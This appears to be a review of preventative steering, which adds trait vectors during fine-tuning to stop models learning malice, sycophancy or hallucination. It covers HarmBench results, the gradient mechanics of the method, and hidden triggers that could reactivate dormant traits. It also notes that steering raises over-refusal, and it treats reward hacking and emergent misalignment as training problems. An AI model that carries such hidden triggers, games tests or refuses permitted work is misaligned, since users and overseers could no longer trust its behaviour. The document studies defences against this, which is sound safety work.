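In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) planted traits such as overconfidence, formality and a habit of mentioning goblins in the training data of Llama-3.1-8B. They altered the answers to 5% of the prompts in an initial round of supervised fine-tuning. Then, for 5% of the DPO prompts, they added preference pairs in which the preferred answer showed the trait. Steering towards the trait during DPO substantially reduced how often the finished model showed it, although the size of the reduction depended on the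 trait. They also propose the reverse, steering against a wanted trait during training so that the model learns it more strongly.

The same group found that DPO on Dolci, a public preference dataset, improved general performance but made models more willing to answer harmful queries, according to *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's summary of the research. Some preferred answers in the data complied with dangerous requests framed as fiction. The group's interventions kept a similar gain in performance without the loss of safety, but only partly removed invented web links and flattery in response to nonsensical physics questions.

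The planted traits are better evidence for steering in DPO than the broader claims about safety and performance are. Steering was one of four interventions, and the summary does not give separate results for it when making the broader claims. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the techniques, which it is building into a product.

### Refusing harmful requests

Tang and colleagues checked whether steering against sycophancy or hallucination also changes how a model handles dangerous requests. They mainly measured the attack success rate on HarmBench, which is the percentage of harmful requests that the model fulfils, according to a classifier. A lower rate is safer.

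| Model | Hallucination data, no steering | Hallucination data, coefficient 3 | Sycophancy data, no steering | Sycophancy data, coefficient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 20% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 48% | 48% |

Steering against hallucination made all three models much more likely to refuse, even though it did little to stop them from hallucinating. Most of the increase in refusals came at coefficients up to 1.25, where hallucination scores were still above 96. A developer who looked only at hallucination, coherence and MMLU would have concluded that steering had done almost nothing.

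Stronger steering was not always safer. In Llama, attack success was lowest (14.5%) at a steering coefficient of 2.25 and rose to 22.0% at 3.

Tang and colleagues also tested the models on StrongREJECT and XSTest. StrongREJECT uses a rubric to score responses to harmful requests, and steering against hallucination lowered these scores, as it did on HarmBench. The improvement was smaller on the unsafe prompts in XSTest. Even with strong steering against hallucination, Qwen2.5-7B complied with roughly 25–30% of them and Qwen2.5-14B with 37–43%.

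For sycophancy, the benchmarks gave conflicting results on whether steering made models safer. Llama's attack success on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while its compliance with unsafe XSTest prompts fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. These changes are small enough that another training run might reverse them. More worryingly, Qwen2.5-14B's compliance on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. HarmBench showed no overall change for that model, and StrongREJECT showed a slight improvement, so a developer who ran only those two tests would have missed the problem.

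Much of the apparent safety gain from hallucination steering may come from preventing damage from the training data. Without steering, attacks on Llama succeeded 61.0% of the time after training on hallucinated answers and 8.2% of the time after training on sycophantic ones. Hallucinated answers teach a model to respond when it should hold back, which could easily weaken refusals too. A vector built from such answers probably includes some general willingness to comply, so adding it during training could protect refusals as a side effect.

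It is harder to tell whether steering only prevented the damage or also made the models more cautious than they were originally, because Tang and colleagues do not give attack success rates for the original models. In Llama, the steered hallucination model was still less safe than the unsteered sycophancy model (22.0% against 8.2%), so there is no sign of extra caution. In the two Qwen models, steering brought attack success well below the level of the sycophancy models, to 4.4% against 20% and 6.3% against 48%. Steering may have made the Qwen models more cautious than the originals, as the clean-data results would suggest. But the sycophantic answers may themselves have weakened refusals, in which case attack success could be below the sycophancy models' level and still above the originals'.

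Extra caution isn't necessarily good either, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on all three measures. XSTest also contains safe prompts that look dangerous, designed to catch models that refuse too much, but Tang and colleagues report results only for the unsafe prompts. Testing the original, undefended and steered models on the safe prompts would show whether steering preserved their ability to tell safe prompts from unsafe ones or just made them refuse more often.

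## Does it work by taking pressure off the weights?

Preventative steering works only partly by taking pressure off the weights. The usual explanation is that the vector supplies the trait during training, so the weights don't need to change to produce it. But when the coefficient is high enough to protect the model well, training pushes the model away from the trait. This push accounts for only some of the protection, and no one yet has a complete explanation.

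### The original account

Anthropic argues that adding the vector removes the pressure on the model to become malicious itself. Tang and colleagues likewise write that the optimiser never has to encode the trait in the weights.

Bhalla and colleagues call this "explaining away" and give it a mathematical form for preference training. Ideally, such training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that reflects how well the answer matches the preferences in the data. They treat this factor as a product of terms, one for each concept that the preferences favour, such as helpfulness or flattery. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

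log π\*(*y*|*x*) = log π₀(*y*|*x*) + (1/β) Σᵢ log *c*ᵢ(*x*, *y*) + *K*(*x*)

Here π₀ is the original model's probability of giving answer *y* to prompt *x*, and π\* is the probability after ideal training. The score *c*ᵢ measures how strongly the answer shows concept *i*, β controls how close the trained model stays to the original, and *K* depends only on the prompt.

Suppose the preferences would multiply the odds of a flattering answer by four. If the vector already multiplies the odds by four during training, the weights don't need to raise them further. If the vector multiplies them by eight, the weights have to halve them to compensate.

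Kaczér and colleagues say that adding the vector forces training to compensate by shifting the weights away from the trait. Anthropic instead describes the vector as removing pressure on the weights to move toward the trait. These two mechanisms can produce different finished models.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose a single number, *w*, describes how far the weights move a model along the trait vector. It starts at 0. The total shift that best fits the training data is *s* = 2, and the developer adds a shift of ε during training. The loss is

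*L* = ½(*w* + ε − *s*)²

The slope of *L* is d*L*/d*w* = *w* + ε − *s*. Gradient descent moves *w* in the opposite direction, so the push on *w* is *s* − *w* − ε. Training ends when the push reaches zero, at *w* = *s* − ε.

| ε | Loss before training | Push at the start | *w* after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −1 | −1 |

Without steering, the weights acquire the whole shift. With ε = 2, the vector removes the pressure, so *w* stays at 0. With ε = 3, the vector overshoots, so training pushes *w* down to −1. When the developer removes the vector, the model has less of the trait than it started with.

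This example leads to four predictions about real models. As the coefficient rises, the push towards the trait should shrink to zero and then reverse. Any push should fade during training as the weights adjust. The loss should be lowest at the coefficient where the push is zero, and a model trained at that coefficient should acquire none of the trait. For malice in Qwen2.5-7B, the first three predictions are roughly right, but the fourth is badly wrong.

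### Measuring the push

Grant and colleagues measured the push in real models using the gradient of the loss *L* with respect to the residual stream *h*. The negative gradient, −∂*L*/∂*h*, is the direction in which a small change to *h* would lower the loss fastest. They compared it with the trait vector *v*:

*C* = cos(−∂*L*/∂*h*, *v*)

This quantity is the gradient cosine, which they averaged over the tokens of the training answers. The gradient is amplifying when the cosine is positive, meaning that the training signal pushes activations further along the trait vector, and attenuating when it is negative, meaning that the signal pushes them back.

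On the heavy "evil" data, the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a gradient cosine of 0.0122 at layer 20. Adding the malice vector at a coefficient of 2 changed it to −0.0214, so the vector reversed the pressure towards malice rather than just removing it. Both cosines are small, partly because the gradient has thousands of coordinates and most of what the model could learn from any one token has little to do with malice.

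Adding a random vector of the same length also made training push against the added vector, and more strongly than adding the malice vector did. This makes sense because training tends to compensate for any large disturbance. But training had not been pushing along the random direction, so there was no push to reverse, and the random vector left the push towards malice in place. This is consistent with its failure to protect the model.

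The gradient cosine is an indirect measure, because training changes weights rather than activations, and changing one weight affects the activations at many tokens. Grant and colleagues therefore took one step of gradient descent on each of 100 "evil" examples, with and without the vector, and measured how the activations had changed with the vector absent. Steering turned the change away from malice in 88% of the examples at layer 16, and in all of them at layers 20 and 24.

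The push also faded during training, as expected from the one-dimensional example. These figures come from the first 100 training examples, so the starting value with the vector differs slightly from the one above.

| Training run | How they measured the cosine | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Without the vector | 0.0122 | −0.0041 |
| Steered | With the vector | −0.0226 | −0.0040 |
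| Steered | Without the vector | 0.0122 | 0.0308 |

With ε = 3 in the example, the push shrinks from −1 to 0 as *w* falls to −1. If the developer then removed the vector, the push towards the trait would be 3, compared with 2 without the vector at the start. Similarly, the steered model's weights had adjusted to the vector, so further training on the "evil" data without steering would have pushed the model towards malice more strongly than at the start.

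The finished models' activations show a similar pattern. The steered model's activations ended 7.0 units further from malice than the original model's, while the undefended model's ended 5.7 units closer. The steered model's activations had settled by about halfway through training and varied by only 0.6 units after that.

Removing pressure cannot explain how steering repairs a model that is already malicious. Before any fine-tuning, the moderate "evil" data gave a gradient cosine of 0.0141. After the model had learned from that data, the cosine was −0.0039, so there was no longer a push toward malice to remove. Adding the vector at a coefficient of 2 changed the cosine to −0.0414, and further training with the vector eliminated nearly all the malice. At least in repair, then, some of the effect must come from pushing the weights away from malice.

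### Changing the gradient directly

To find out whether the push causes the model to acquire the trait, Grant and colleagues altered the gradient itself during training. Let *g* = −∂*L*/∂*h*, let *u* be the malice vector scaled to length 1, and let *a* = *g* · *u* be the component of *g* along it. At every token and every layer, they replaced *g* in one of three ways:

- Attenuate: *g* − *au* − |*a*|*u*, which makes the component along the vector negative.
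- Amplify: *g* − *au* + |*a*|*u*, which makes it positive.
- Remove: *g* − *au*, which makes it zero.

With the earlier malice vector (3, 4), *u* is (0.6, 0.8). If *g* = (2, 1), then *a* = 2. Removing the component along *u* leaves (0.8, −0.6), and attenuating gives (−0.4, −2.2). Amplifying leaves *g* unchanged, since its component is already positive.

The table shows the malice scores after one pass through the training data.

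| Training | Normal gradient | Attenuate | Amplify | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Evil" data, no steering | 90.0 | 0.5 | 96.1 | 89.6 |
| "Evil" data, steering at coefficient 2 | 23.6 | 0.4 | 91.5 | 43.2 |
| Harmless data, no steering | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.7 | 0.0 |
| "Evil" data, no steering, random direction altered instead | 90.0 | 91.5 | 91.8 | 90.2 |

Forcing the gradient to attenuate was enough to prevent almost all the malice, and it lowered coherence only from 89.4 to 81.8. Forcing it to amplify made the model malicious even on harmless data, but that model's coherence was only 47.5. It therefore matters which way the gradient is forced, but the result doesn't show that amplification produces a malicious model that otherwise works well. Altering a random direction had almost no effect.

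Removing the component barely helped, and the model still scored 89.6 for malice. So a model can learn malice without any push along the malice vector, presumably through other directions.

This does not quite refute Anthropic's account. Removing part of the gradient leaves the malicious answers as unlikely as before, so the model can still lower its loss by becoming malicious in some other way. Steering might instead make those answers more likely, which would leave less for the model to learn. The loss measurements in the next part test whether it does.

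Under steering, removing the component raised malice from 23.6 to 43.2. Steering reduced malice by 66 points with the normal gradient and by 46 points without the component, so about 70% of the protection remained. These are single runs, so the exact share could change with another seed, but most of the protection seems to come from something other than the push along the vector.

Another result supports the same conclusion. When Grant and colleagues trained on harmless data and forced the gradient to amplify the trait, the undefended model's malice peaked at 98.4, while the steered model's never rose above 1.0 at any checkpoint coherent enough to count. Steering must have protected the model in some other way, because the manipulation had overridden any push back along the vector. On "evil" data, though, steering gave almost no protection against the same manipulation.

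Grant and colleagues also examined the whole change that steering made to the gradient, not just the part along the malice vector. One direction accounted for 65.2% of the change, measured by squared magnitude, but its cosine with the malice vector was only 0.254. They calculated from this that at most about 8% of the whole change lay along the malice vector. At a coefficient of 9, which gives much better protection, the main direction of change had an even lower cosine with the malice vector, 0.154.

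A small component can still have a large effect, as the forced gradients show. But the rest of the change is a plausible source of both the remaining protection and side effects. For example, Tang and colleagues found that steering against hallucination changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination.

The gradient manipulations provide evidence only about short training runs. When Grant and colleagues forced attenuation for three passes, the average activation along the malice vector went from −22.8 to −859.8 and the model wrote gibberish. In the one-dimensional example, forced attenuation would lower *w* at every step, and the steps would grow as *w* moved further from the value that fits the data. Ordinary steering avoids this because it pushes the weights less as they adjust. With a coefficient of 100, however, the weights could not compensate without leaving the range in which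 the model works, and the model collapsed in a similar way.

### What happens to the loss

If the vector supplies what the model would otherwise learn, adding it should make the training answers more probable and so lower the loss. Grant and colleagues tested this on the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by measuring its loss on the heavy "evil" answers with the vector added at different coefficients.

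Adding the vector at small coefficients lowered the loss. The loss was lowest at a coefficient of 0.75 and still below its unsteered level at 1, but it rose beyond that. At a coefficient of 2, the average loss per token was 3.968, compared with 3.703 without the vector, so the typical token's probability fell from about 2.5% to 1.9%. A random vector of the same length raised the loss almost as much, to 3.938.

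At the coefficient used in the main experiments, the malice vector made malicious answers harder for the model to predict. Yet protection kept improving as the loss rose, and was almost complete at a coefficient of 9. A lower loss on the training data therefore does not explain the protection at high coefficients.

The loss and the push are closely linked. Steering replaces the residual stream *h*ₜ at each token *t* with *h′*ₜ = *h*ₜ + ε*v*. Raising ε slightly therefore moves every *h′*ₜ along *v*, and the chain rule gives the total effect on the loss:

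d*L*/dε = Σₜ (∂*L*/∂*h′*ₜ) · *v*

Each term is the effect at one token. The sum is negative if the gradient is amplifying on balance, because moving further along *v* then lowers the loss, and positive if the gradient is attenuating on balance, because a larger coefficient then raises the loss. The sum is zero at the lowest loss along the curve. The link is exact in the one-dimensional example, where d*L*/dε and d*L*/d*w* both equal *w* + ε − *s*.

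A rising loss and a push away from the trait are therefore signs of the same overshoot and don't count as independent evidence. Grant and colleagues checked the relation on 44 curves, using two vectors, two datasets and several kinds of prompt. The sum changed sign within 0.06 of the coefficient with the lowest loss, and the gradient cosine within 0.41. The cosine is less exact because it gives every token equal weight and leaves out the prompt tokens.

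For malice in this model, these results rule out "explaining away" in the strict sense at the coefficients that protect well, because the vector no longer makes the training answers more probable. The explanation may still hold for the preference training that Bhalla and colleagues studied. The loss there depends on the gap between a preferred answer and a rejected one, and a vector could widen that gap while making both answers less probable. Grant and colleagues did not measure this.

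### Where the simple account fails

According to the one-dimensional example, steering should protect the model completely at the coefficient where the loss is lowest. For malice in Qwen2.5-7B, that coefficient is about 0.75. At a coefficient of 1, the push has already reversed, so the model should end up slightly less malicious than it began. Instead it scored 63.3, more than two-thirds of the undefended model's 91.7.

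This refutes the idea that the vector only has to supply the average shift that best fits the data. The forced gradients still support the broader idea that steering works by changing the training signal. Kaczér and colleagues' description fits better, since training does push back at the coefficients that work. But it is incomplete, because most of the protection remained when Grant and colleagues removed the push along the vector.

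The failure may occur because the example has only one *w*, whereas a real model can learn different shifts for different tokens. Suppose half the tokens in the training answers are openly malicious and fit best with a shift of 4, while the other half are ordinary and fit best with no shift. The model can tell the two kinds apart and learns a separate *w* for each kind.

| ε | *w* for malicious tokens | *w* for ordinary tokens | Average *w* |
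|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | −4 | −2 |

Before training, the average loss is lowest at ε = 2, where the pushes on the two kinds of token cancel. At that value, the model still acquires half of the malicious shift. Blocking the whole shift requires ε = 4, where the loss is higher. At ε = 3, the average *w* is below its starting point, but the model still moves towards malice on the tokens where it matters. This resembles the steered Qwen model, whose average activation moved well away from malice while its malice score rose to 33.3.

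The two-token example is only a hypothesis. Grant and colleagues leave open how the vector changes the loss on the tokens that carry the trait. Measuring the gradient cosine separately on those tokens would be a good test of the hypothesis. If it is right, the push on those tokens should still be amplifying at coefficients well above 0.75.

Another possible reason is that a single vector captures only part of the trait. There is some evidence for this in the sycophancy results. On the sycophantic data, the original model's gradient cosine along the sycophancy vector was −0.0013, so on average training did not initially push the model towards the trait along that vector, but undefended training still raised the sycophancy score to 94.1. The model may also learn to show a trait only under certain conditions, such as when the vector is present, which would change how much of the trait appears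 after training.

### Using one trait's vector against another

Grant and colleagues also tested whether the malice vector protects against sycophancy, and vice versa. The table shows the score for the trait in the training data.

| Training data | No vector | Matching vector, 1.5 | Other vector, 1.5 | Other vector, 3 | Other vector, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Evil" (other vector: sycophancy) | 91.7 | 44.5 | 87.1 | 84.8 | 81.4 |
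| Sycophantic (other vector: malice) | 94.1 | 56.2 | 80.6 | 77.4 | 59.2 |

At a coefficient of 5, the malice vector reduced sycophancy by 35 points, almost as much as the sycophancy vector did at 1.5. The sycophancy vector reduced malice by only 10 points at the same coefficient. The two vectors have similar lengths at the steered layer, so a difference in steering strength does not explain the gap.

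The gradient cosine had predicted this before training. On sycophantic data, adding the malice vector produced a strong push away from sycophancy. On "evil" data, adding the sycophancy vector did not remove the push towards malice. The cosine at layer 20 was 0.007 even at a coefficient of 5.

Overlap between the two vectors can't fully explain the asymmetry. If the malice vector points partly towards sycophancy, the sycophancy vector points partly towards malice to the same degree. The difference probably depends on how the later layers respond to each vector. Perhaps a shift towards malice changes the model's whole manner towards the user, including its sincerity, whereas a shift towards flattery can leave its willingness to harm people unchanged.

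A developer who steers against malice may therefore also get some protection against sycophancy. But the sycophancy vector is a better choice for that purpose, because the malice vector needs a much larger coefficient, which is more likely to interfere with whatever else the model is meant to learn.

### Checking a vector before training

To choose the right vector, a developer needs to know which trait the data is likely to teach. Anthropic estimates this from how strongly the training examples activate each trait vector. It tested the estimate on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with language models. Models trained on the highest-scoring examples showed more of the trait than models trained on random examples, even after another language model had removed the examples that displayed the trait openly. Requests for romantic or sexual roleplay tended to activate the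 sycophancy vector, and answers to vague questions tended to promote hallucination.

The gradient cosine helps a developer judge whether steering with a given vector is likely to work. The developer runs a few hundred training examples through the original model, with and without the vector, and computes the gradient each time. If adding the vector changes the gradient from amplifying to attenuating, that is a good sign. The check needs no fine-tuning, so it is quick to repeat for different vectors and coefficients.

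The gradient check worked well for pirate speech in Qwen3-4B. The vector reversed the push at a coefficient of 3, and steering at that coefficient cut pirate speech from 95.2 to 2.5. Adding the same vector to the original model had not made it talk like a pirate, so this more obvious test failed to predict the result. The gradient check also correctly predicted that steering would do little to prevent hallucination in the same model. The data already pushed activations away from the hallucination vector. No coefficient up to 12 produced an amplifying push that steering could reverse, and steering at 3 gave almost no protection.

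But the gradient check can mislead, as some of these results show.

| Model and trait | Coefficient | Cosine without vector | Cosine with vector | Trait score, no defence | Trait score, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, malice | 2 | 0.012 | −0.021 | 91.7 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pirate speech | 2 | 0.023 | −0.052 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hallucination | 9 | 0.009 | −0.044 | 99.3 | 86.0 |
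| Qwen2.5-7B, sycophancy | 2 | −0.001 | −0.023 | 94.1 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Spanish | 2 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 79.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, malice | 6 | 0.003 | −0.065 | 90.9 | 55.8 |

Hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B is the most worrying case. The push reversed at a coefficient of about 1.1 and was strongly attenuating at 9. A developer who relied on the check would have expected good protection but got very little.

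The check can also wrongly suggest that a vector won't work. For sycophancy, the data had no amplifying push to reverse, yet steering cut the sycophancy score by more than half. For Spanish, the cosine hardly changed at a coefficient of 2, but steering blocked the habit completely. That coefficient falls in a narrow range where the loss briefly stops rising, so the average push is close to zero. At 1.5 and 3, the cosine was clearly attenuating (−0.092 and −0.053), so checking several coefficients would have avoided this mistake.

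The size of the change also doesn't predict how well steering will work. The cosine changed about twice as much for malice in Llama as in Qwen2.5-7B, but Llama had the higher malice score after steering.

A short trial run is a more direct test. A developer could use the gradient cosine to narrow down the vectors and coefficients, then train briefly with the most promising ones and measure the trait itself.

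## Is the trait prevented, or only tied to the missing vector?

A steered model could score well on all these tests and still have learned the trait. During fine-tuning, the malice vector is present for every malicious answer, so the model might learn to be malicious only when the vector is there. That would fit the training data as well as becoming malicious in general. Removing the vector would then hide the malice. This is conditional learning, in which a model learns a trait but shows it only when some cue from training is present.

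The evidence counts against the simplest version of this explanation, in which any constant signal during training would serve as the cue. But the malice that remains in steered models depends heavily on the system prompt, so some conditional learning probably occurs. It is still unclear whether the models also learn to associate malice with the vector itself.

The difference matters for safety because developers test and release the model without the vector. Those tests are a fair guide to the model's behaviour if it never acquired the trait, but a dormant trait could return in response to something the developers didn't test, such as an unusual prompt.

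The same worry arose earlier about inoculation prompting, which uses an instruction instead of the vector. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest that their models might learn to show the trait only when a trigger is present, and found that certain prompts could still bring it out.

### How a model could learn the link

The earlier malice vector (3, 4) has length 5, so steering with a coefficient of 2 adds 10 to an activation's component along it. If that component starts at 2, the later layers receive 12. Those layers could learn to produce malicious text only when the component is above 8. Once the vector is removed, the component stays near 2 and the model seems harmless, but a prompt that raised the component to 9 would make the model malicious.

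Only the layers after the steered one receive the vector. In Grant and colleagues' main experiments, the vector is added after layer 20 of 28, so only the last eight layers could learn to respond to it. With steering at every layer, almost the whole model could. This might make conditional learning more likely, but that is only a guess.

Models can learn to show a trait only under a particular condition. Tan and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code whose prompts contained a trigger, and 6,000 examples of secure code whose prompts did not. The model became misaligned when the trigger was present and behaved well otherwise. The secure examples taught it to behave well without the trigger, but preventative steering has no such examples, because the vector is present throughout training. The loss is the same whether or not the model's malice depends on the vector, so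 the model would learn the link only if that happened to be the easiest way to fit the data.

The vector already supplies part of the malice that the training data teaches. When Grant and colleagues added the malice vector to the original Qwen3-4B at a coefficient of 2, its malice score was 42.8. Training on the heavy "evil" data without the vector raised the score to 90.4. A model trained with the vector can therefore fit the data by learning only the remaining malice, which may well be the easiest way to fit it. The model may learn this remaining malice in a form that works only when the vector is present.

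Riché and colleagues make a similar argument for their own defence, which replaces the vector with a frozen adapter that carries the unwanted trait. They suggest that whatever the model still learns of the trait will build on this adapter and stop working once the developer removes the adapter. They also argue that removing it takes away the cue that would trigger the trait.

This is still conditional learning, but with a cue that users supposedly can't supply. That claim is weaker when the cue is a vector, because ordinary text can push activations in a similar direction. Grant and colleagues measured how prompts asking for malice changed the activations of Qwen2.5-7B. At layer 20, the average change had a cosine similarity of 0.61 with the malice vector. A user who asks the model to play a villain might therefore partly restore the missing cue.

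### Does any constant signal work?

If the model can tie the trait to any added vector, a meaningless one should work as well as the malice vector. Grant and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B on the heavy "evil" data with other vectors, scaled to the same length as the malice vector. The random vector mentioned earlier left 98% of the undefended model's malice, and a sycophancy vector left 95%. The malice vector left about 36%.

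A random vector also did little to reduce pirate speech in Qwen3-4B. It lowered the score from 95.2 to 89.2, whereas the pirate vector almost eliminated pirate speech.

So an arbitrary cue isn't enough to produce conditional learning, but these controls don't rule it out for a cue related to the trait. The malice vector already makes the original model malicious, and training can build on that effect. A random vector has no such effect, so the model may learn to ignore it.

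The results for inoculation prompting show why one unrelated vector is a limited test. Prompts with random facts or instructions to be neutral left at least 95% of the malice in place on average. Prompts with instructions to be sycophantic left 66% on average, but the underlying scores ranged from 12.1 to 84.0 depending on the wording. Some prompts can therefore suppress a trait they don't describe. The sycophancy vector did not have this effect here, but another unrelated vector might.

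Other measurements suggest that the model did not merely hide the trait. As the previous section described, training with the malice vector moved the model's activations away from malice even when the vector was absent. There would be no obvious reason for this shift if the model had only learned to be malicious when the vector is present. However, a model could move away from malice in general and still learn to show it when the vector is present.

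### Changing the system prompt

The clearest evidence for conditional learning involves the system prompt rather than the missing vector. Grant and colleagues trained their models with the system prompt "You are an LLM chatbot." and normally tested them with the same prompt, but they also repeated the tests with Qwen's default system prompt. The table shows malice scores for models trained on the heavy "evil" data. The approximate figures are calculated from reported percentages and changes.

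| Training | Tested with the training prompt | Tested with Qwen's default prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| Malice vector, coefficient 2 | 33.3 | 4.8 |
| Random vector, same length | about 90 | about 85 |
| Inoculation prompting | 31.6 | 1.2 |
| Inoculation with sycophancy prompts (average) | about 60 | about 9 |

Changing one short instruction unrelated to malice removed about 86% of the malice that remained after steering, but only 7% of the malice in the undefended model. Grant and colleagues conclude that the defences partly depend on the training context.

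This shows that much of the malice that remains visible is tied to the system prompt. The vector was absent from both tests, so they don't show whether the model ties malice to it as well. A model that learns one of these links could plausibly learn the other, but that is indirect evidence.

The comparison with the undefended model may also exaggerate the effect of steering. An answer can become somewhat less malicious and still be rated near 100, so changes are harder to detect in models that score near the top of the scale. Both of the models that scored that high lost little of their malice, while the models with intermediate scores all lost most of it, whichever defence they had. Perhaps a weakly learned trait depends more on context in general, and steering matters only because it weakens the trait.

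In either case, a developer who tested the steered model only with Qwen's default prompt would see a score of 4.8 and might release it. A customer who then used the prompt from training would get a model that scores 33.3. Developers should therefore test under the system prompt used in training as well as the one they expect customers to use.

### Trying to bring the trait back

A more direct approach is to restore the cues from training and see whether the trait returns. A team of research fellows did this in an informal online post comparing preventative steering with inoculation prompting. Both methods had suppressed the unwanted traits in ordinary tests. The team then put back the inoculation prompt, the prompts used to extract the vector, or the vector itself.

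| Training data | Model | Cue put back | Trait in steered models, compared with prompt-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths answers that agree with the user | Gemma 2B | Inoculation prompt | Less |
| False answers to trivia questions | Qwen3-32B | Inoculation prompt, extraction prompts or vector | Less |
| Examples of reward hacking | Mistral-Small-24B | Inoculation prompt | About the same |
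| Examples of reward hacking | Mistral-Small-24B | Extraction prompts | Less on average |
| Maths answers in two or three languages | Mistral-Small-24B | Inoculation prompt | Less |

In the first experiment, the users in the training data proposed correct answers, and the model learned to agree with them. The team tested whether it would also agree with wrong answers. In the language experiments, the unwanted trait was answering in one of the languages, such as Spanish. For false trivia and reward hacking, the team measured emergent misalignment.

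These results favour steering, but the comparison under the inoculation prompt isn't fair. The prompt-trained models had that prompt throughout training, while the steered models were trained without it. If each model ties the trait to the cue it was trained with, the prompt should bring out more of the trait in the prompt-trained models. The extraction prompts are a fairer test because they push activations in roughly the direction of the vector, and the steered models did better on them too.

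The fairest cue for testing a steered model is the vector it was trained with. In the false-trivia experiment, adding this vector produced little misalignment in the steered model, but it also produced little in the original and undefended models, so it was a poor way to elicit misalignment from any of them. In the reward-hacking experiment, the vector produced less misalignment than the inoculation prompt did.

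### Objections to these tests

One commenter on the comparison argued that the misalignment results were too weak to support firm conclusions. Without a defence, only 2.6% of answers were misaligned after training on false trivia, and 1.4% after training on reward hacking. The team measured these rates with just eight questions, so a single question that drew misaligned answers 11% of the time could produce the whole 1.4%. Collecting more answers to the same questions would not solve this problem.

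The commenter added that these eight questions may overstate misalignment. In Betley and colleagues' original work on emergent misalignment, the rate was about two-thirds lower on a set of questions fixed in advance. The team averaged its main results over three training runs. This reduces the effect of chance in training but does not make up for having so few questions.

This objection also weakens the one result that counts against steering. In the reward-hacking experiment, steered and prompt-trained models were about equally misaligned under the inoculation prompt. But the team said that this setting had no significant conditional misalignment to begin with, and that the prompt-trained model was less misaligned under the prompt than the undefended model. We can therefore learn little about either method from this tie.

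Another concern was that the team might have tested only prompts requesting the trait. A model that behaves maliciously when told to may just be following instructions. A hidden trigger is more worrying when it doesn't mention the trait, because a user could set it off by accident. This objection applies fully to the reward-hacking experiment, where the inoculation prompt was "You are a malicious, evil assistant."

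It applies less to the false-trivia experiment. The inoculation prompt there told the model to give wrong answers to trivia questions but to be truthful and helpful otherwise, so it did not request broad misalignment. The team also tried two related prompts, one asking for "obvious answers" to trivia and one for "right answers", but stated no conclusion from them.

Training could also confuse the results by making a model worse at following any instruction, or more likely to refuse harmful ones. In either case, the model would show less of the trait when asked to, even if the trait were still there. This is a real possibility for steered models, because Tang and colleagues found that steering against hallucination greatly increased refusals. The team that ran the sycophancy experiment noted that restoring the prompt also changed how well the model did the maths.

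### A test that could tell the two apart

The vector can make even the original model malicious, so adding it back to the steered model is informative only with a comparison. The test should add the same vector at the same strength to both models. The scores below are invented.

| Model | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 45 |
| Steered, if training prevented the trait | 0 | 45 or lower |
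| Steered, if training tied the trait to the vector | 0 | 90 |

If the steered model scored 90, it would have learned extra malice that appears only with the vector. A developer would then need to know whether users could elicit that malice with prompts. To find out, researchers could give the steered and original models prompts that raise the component along the malice vector, including some that never mention malice, and check whether the steered model becomes more malicious than the original. They should also measure refusals and obedience to harmless instructions, so that they don't mistake a change in either for a change in the trait.

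Researchers could gather further evidence by training both models on a few malicious examples without the vector and comparing how quickly they become malicious. If the steered model already contained the trait, it might need fewer examples. But speed alone wouldn't settle the question, because the steered model would start with a stronger push towards malice (see the previous section).

Parts of this test have been run. The fellows' false-trivia experiment tested the original, undefended and steered models with the vector restored, but the data had produced so little misalignment that there was little for steering to hide. Riché and colleagues searched for hidden triggers with prompts that do not request the trait, such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant." They focused on inoculation prompts and adapters, but also searched steered models and report similar conclusions.

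The heavy "evil" data would be a much stronger test, because it teaches far more malice. Grant and colleagues trained steered models on this data and measured their activations with the vector restored, but they do not report how malicious the models' answers were in that condition.

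## How does it compare with other ways to keep a trait out during training?

Preventative steering is one of the stronger defences during fine-tuning, but researchers don't agree that it is the best. Three groups have compared it with several rivals, and each ranked a method of its own first. Its closest rival is inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction instead of a vector. Steering is much better at removing a trait that a model already has, but prompts are easier to use and are supported by published evidence from production training.

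| Defence | What the developer does during training | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Preventative steering | Adds a trait vector to the activations | A vector that represents the trait |
| Inoculation prompting | Adds an instruction to show the trait | Usually, a model that can show the trait when asked |
| Inoculation adapters | Attaches a frozen adapter that produces the trait | Data that shows only the trait |
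| Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) | Removes directions linked to the trait | A way to find those directions |
| Drift penalties | Adds a cost for moving away from the original model | A copy of the original model |
| Latent blocking (BLOCK-EM) | Adds a cost for strengthening certain internal features | A sparse autoencoder, and a misaligned model to find the features |
| Safe data | Mixes harmless examples into the training data | A suitable set of examples |

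All of these defences stop when training stops, so the finished model runs normally.

### Inoculation prompting

Suppose a company wants to teach a model to write code, but the solutions in its data cheat by passing only the one test the model can see. With inoculation prompting, the company tells the model to cheat in every training prompt, then leaves that instruction out when the model is in use. The instruction already makes cheating likely, so the model doesn't have to become as prone to cheating by default to fit the data.

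Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper from the one by Tan and colleagues with the same main title. They trained the base version of Qwen2-7B only on cheating solutions. With two of the four prompts they tried, the model solved more problems correctly than before training. It apparently learned from the examples to follow instructions and write valid code without picking up the cheating.

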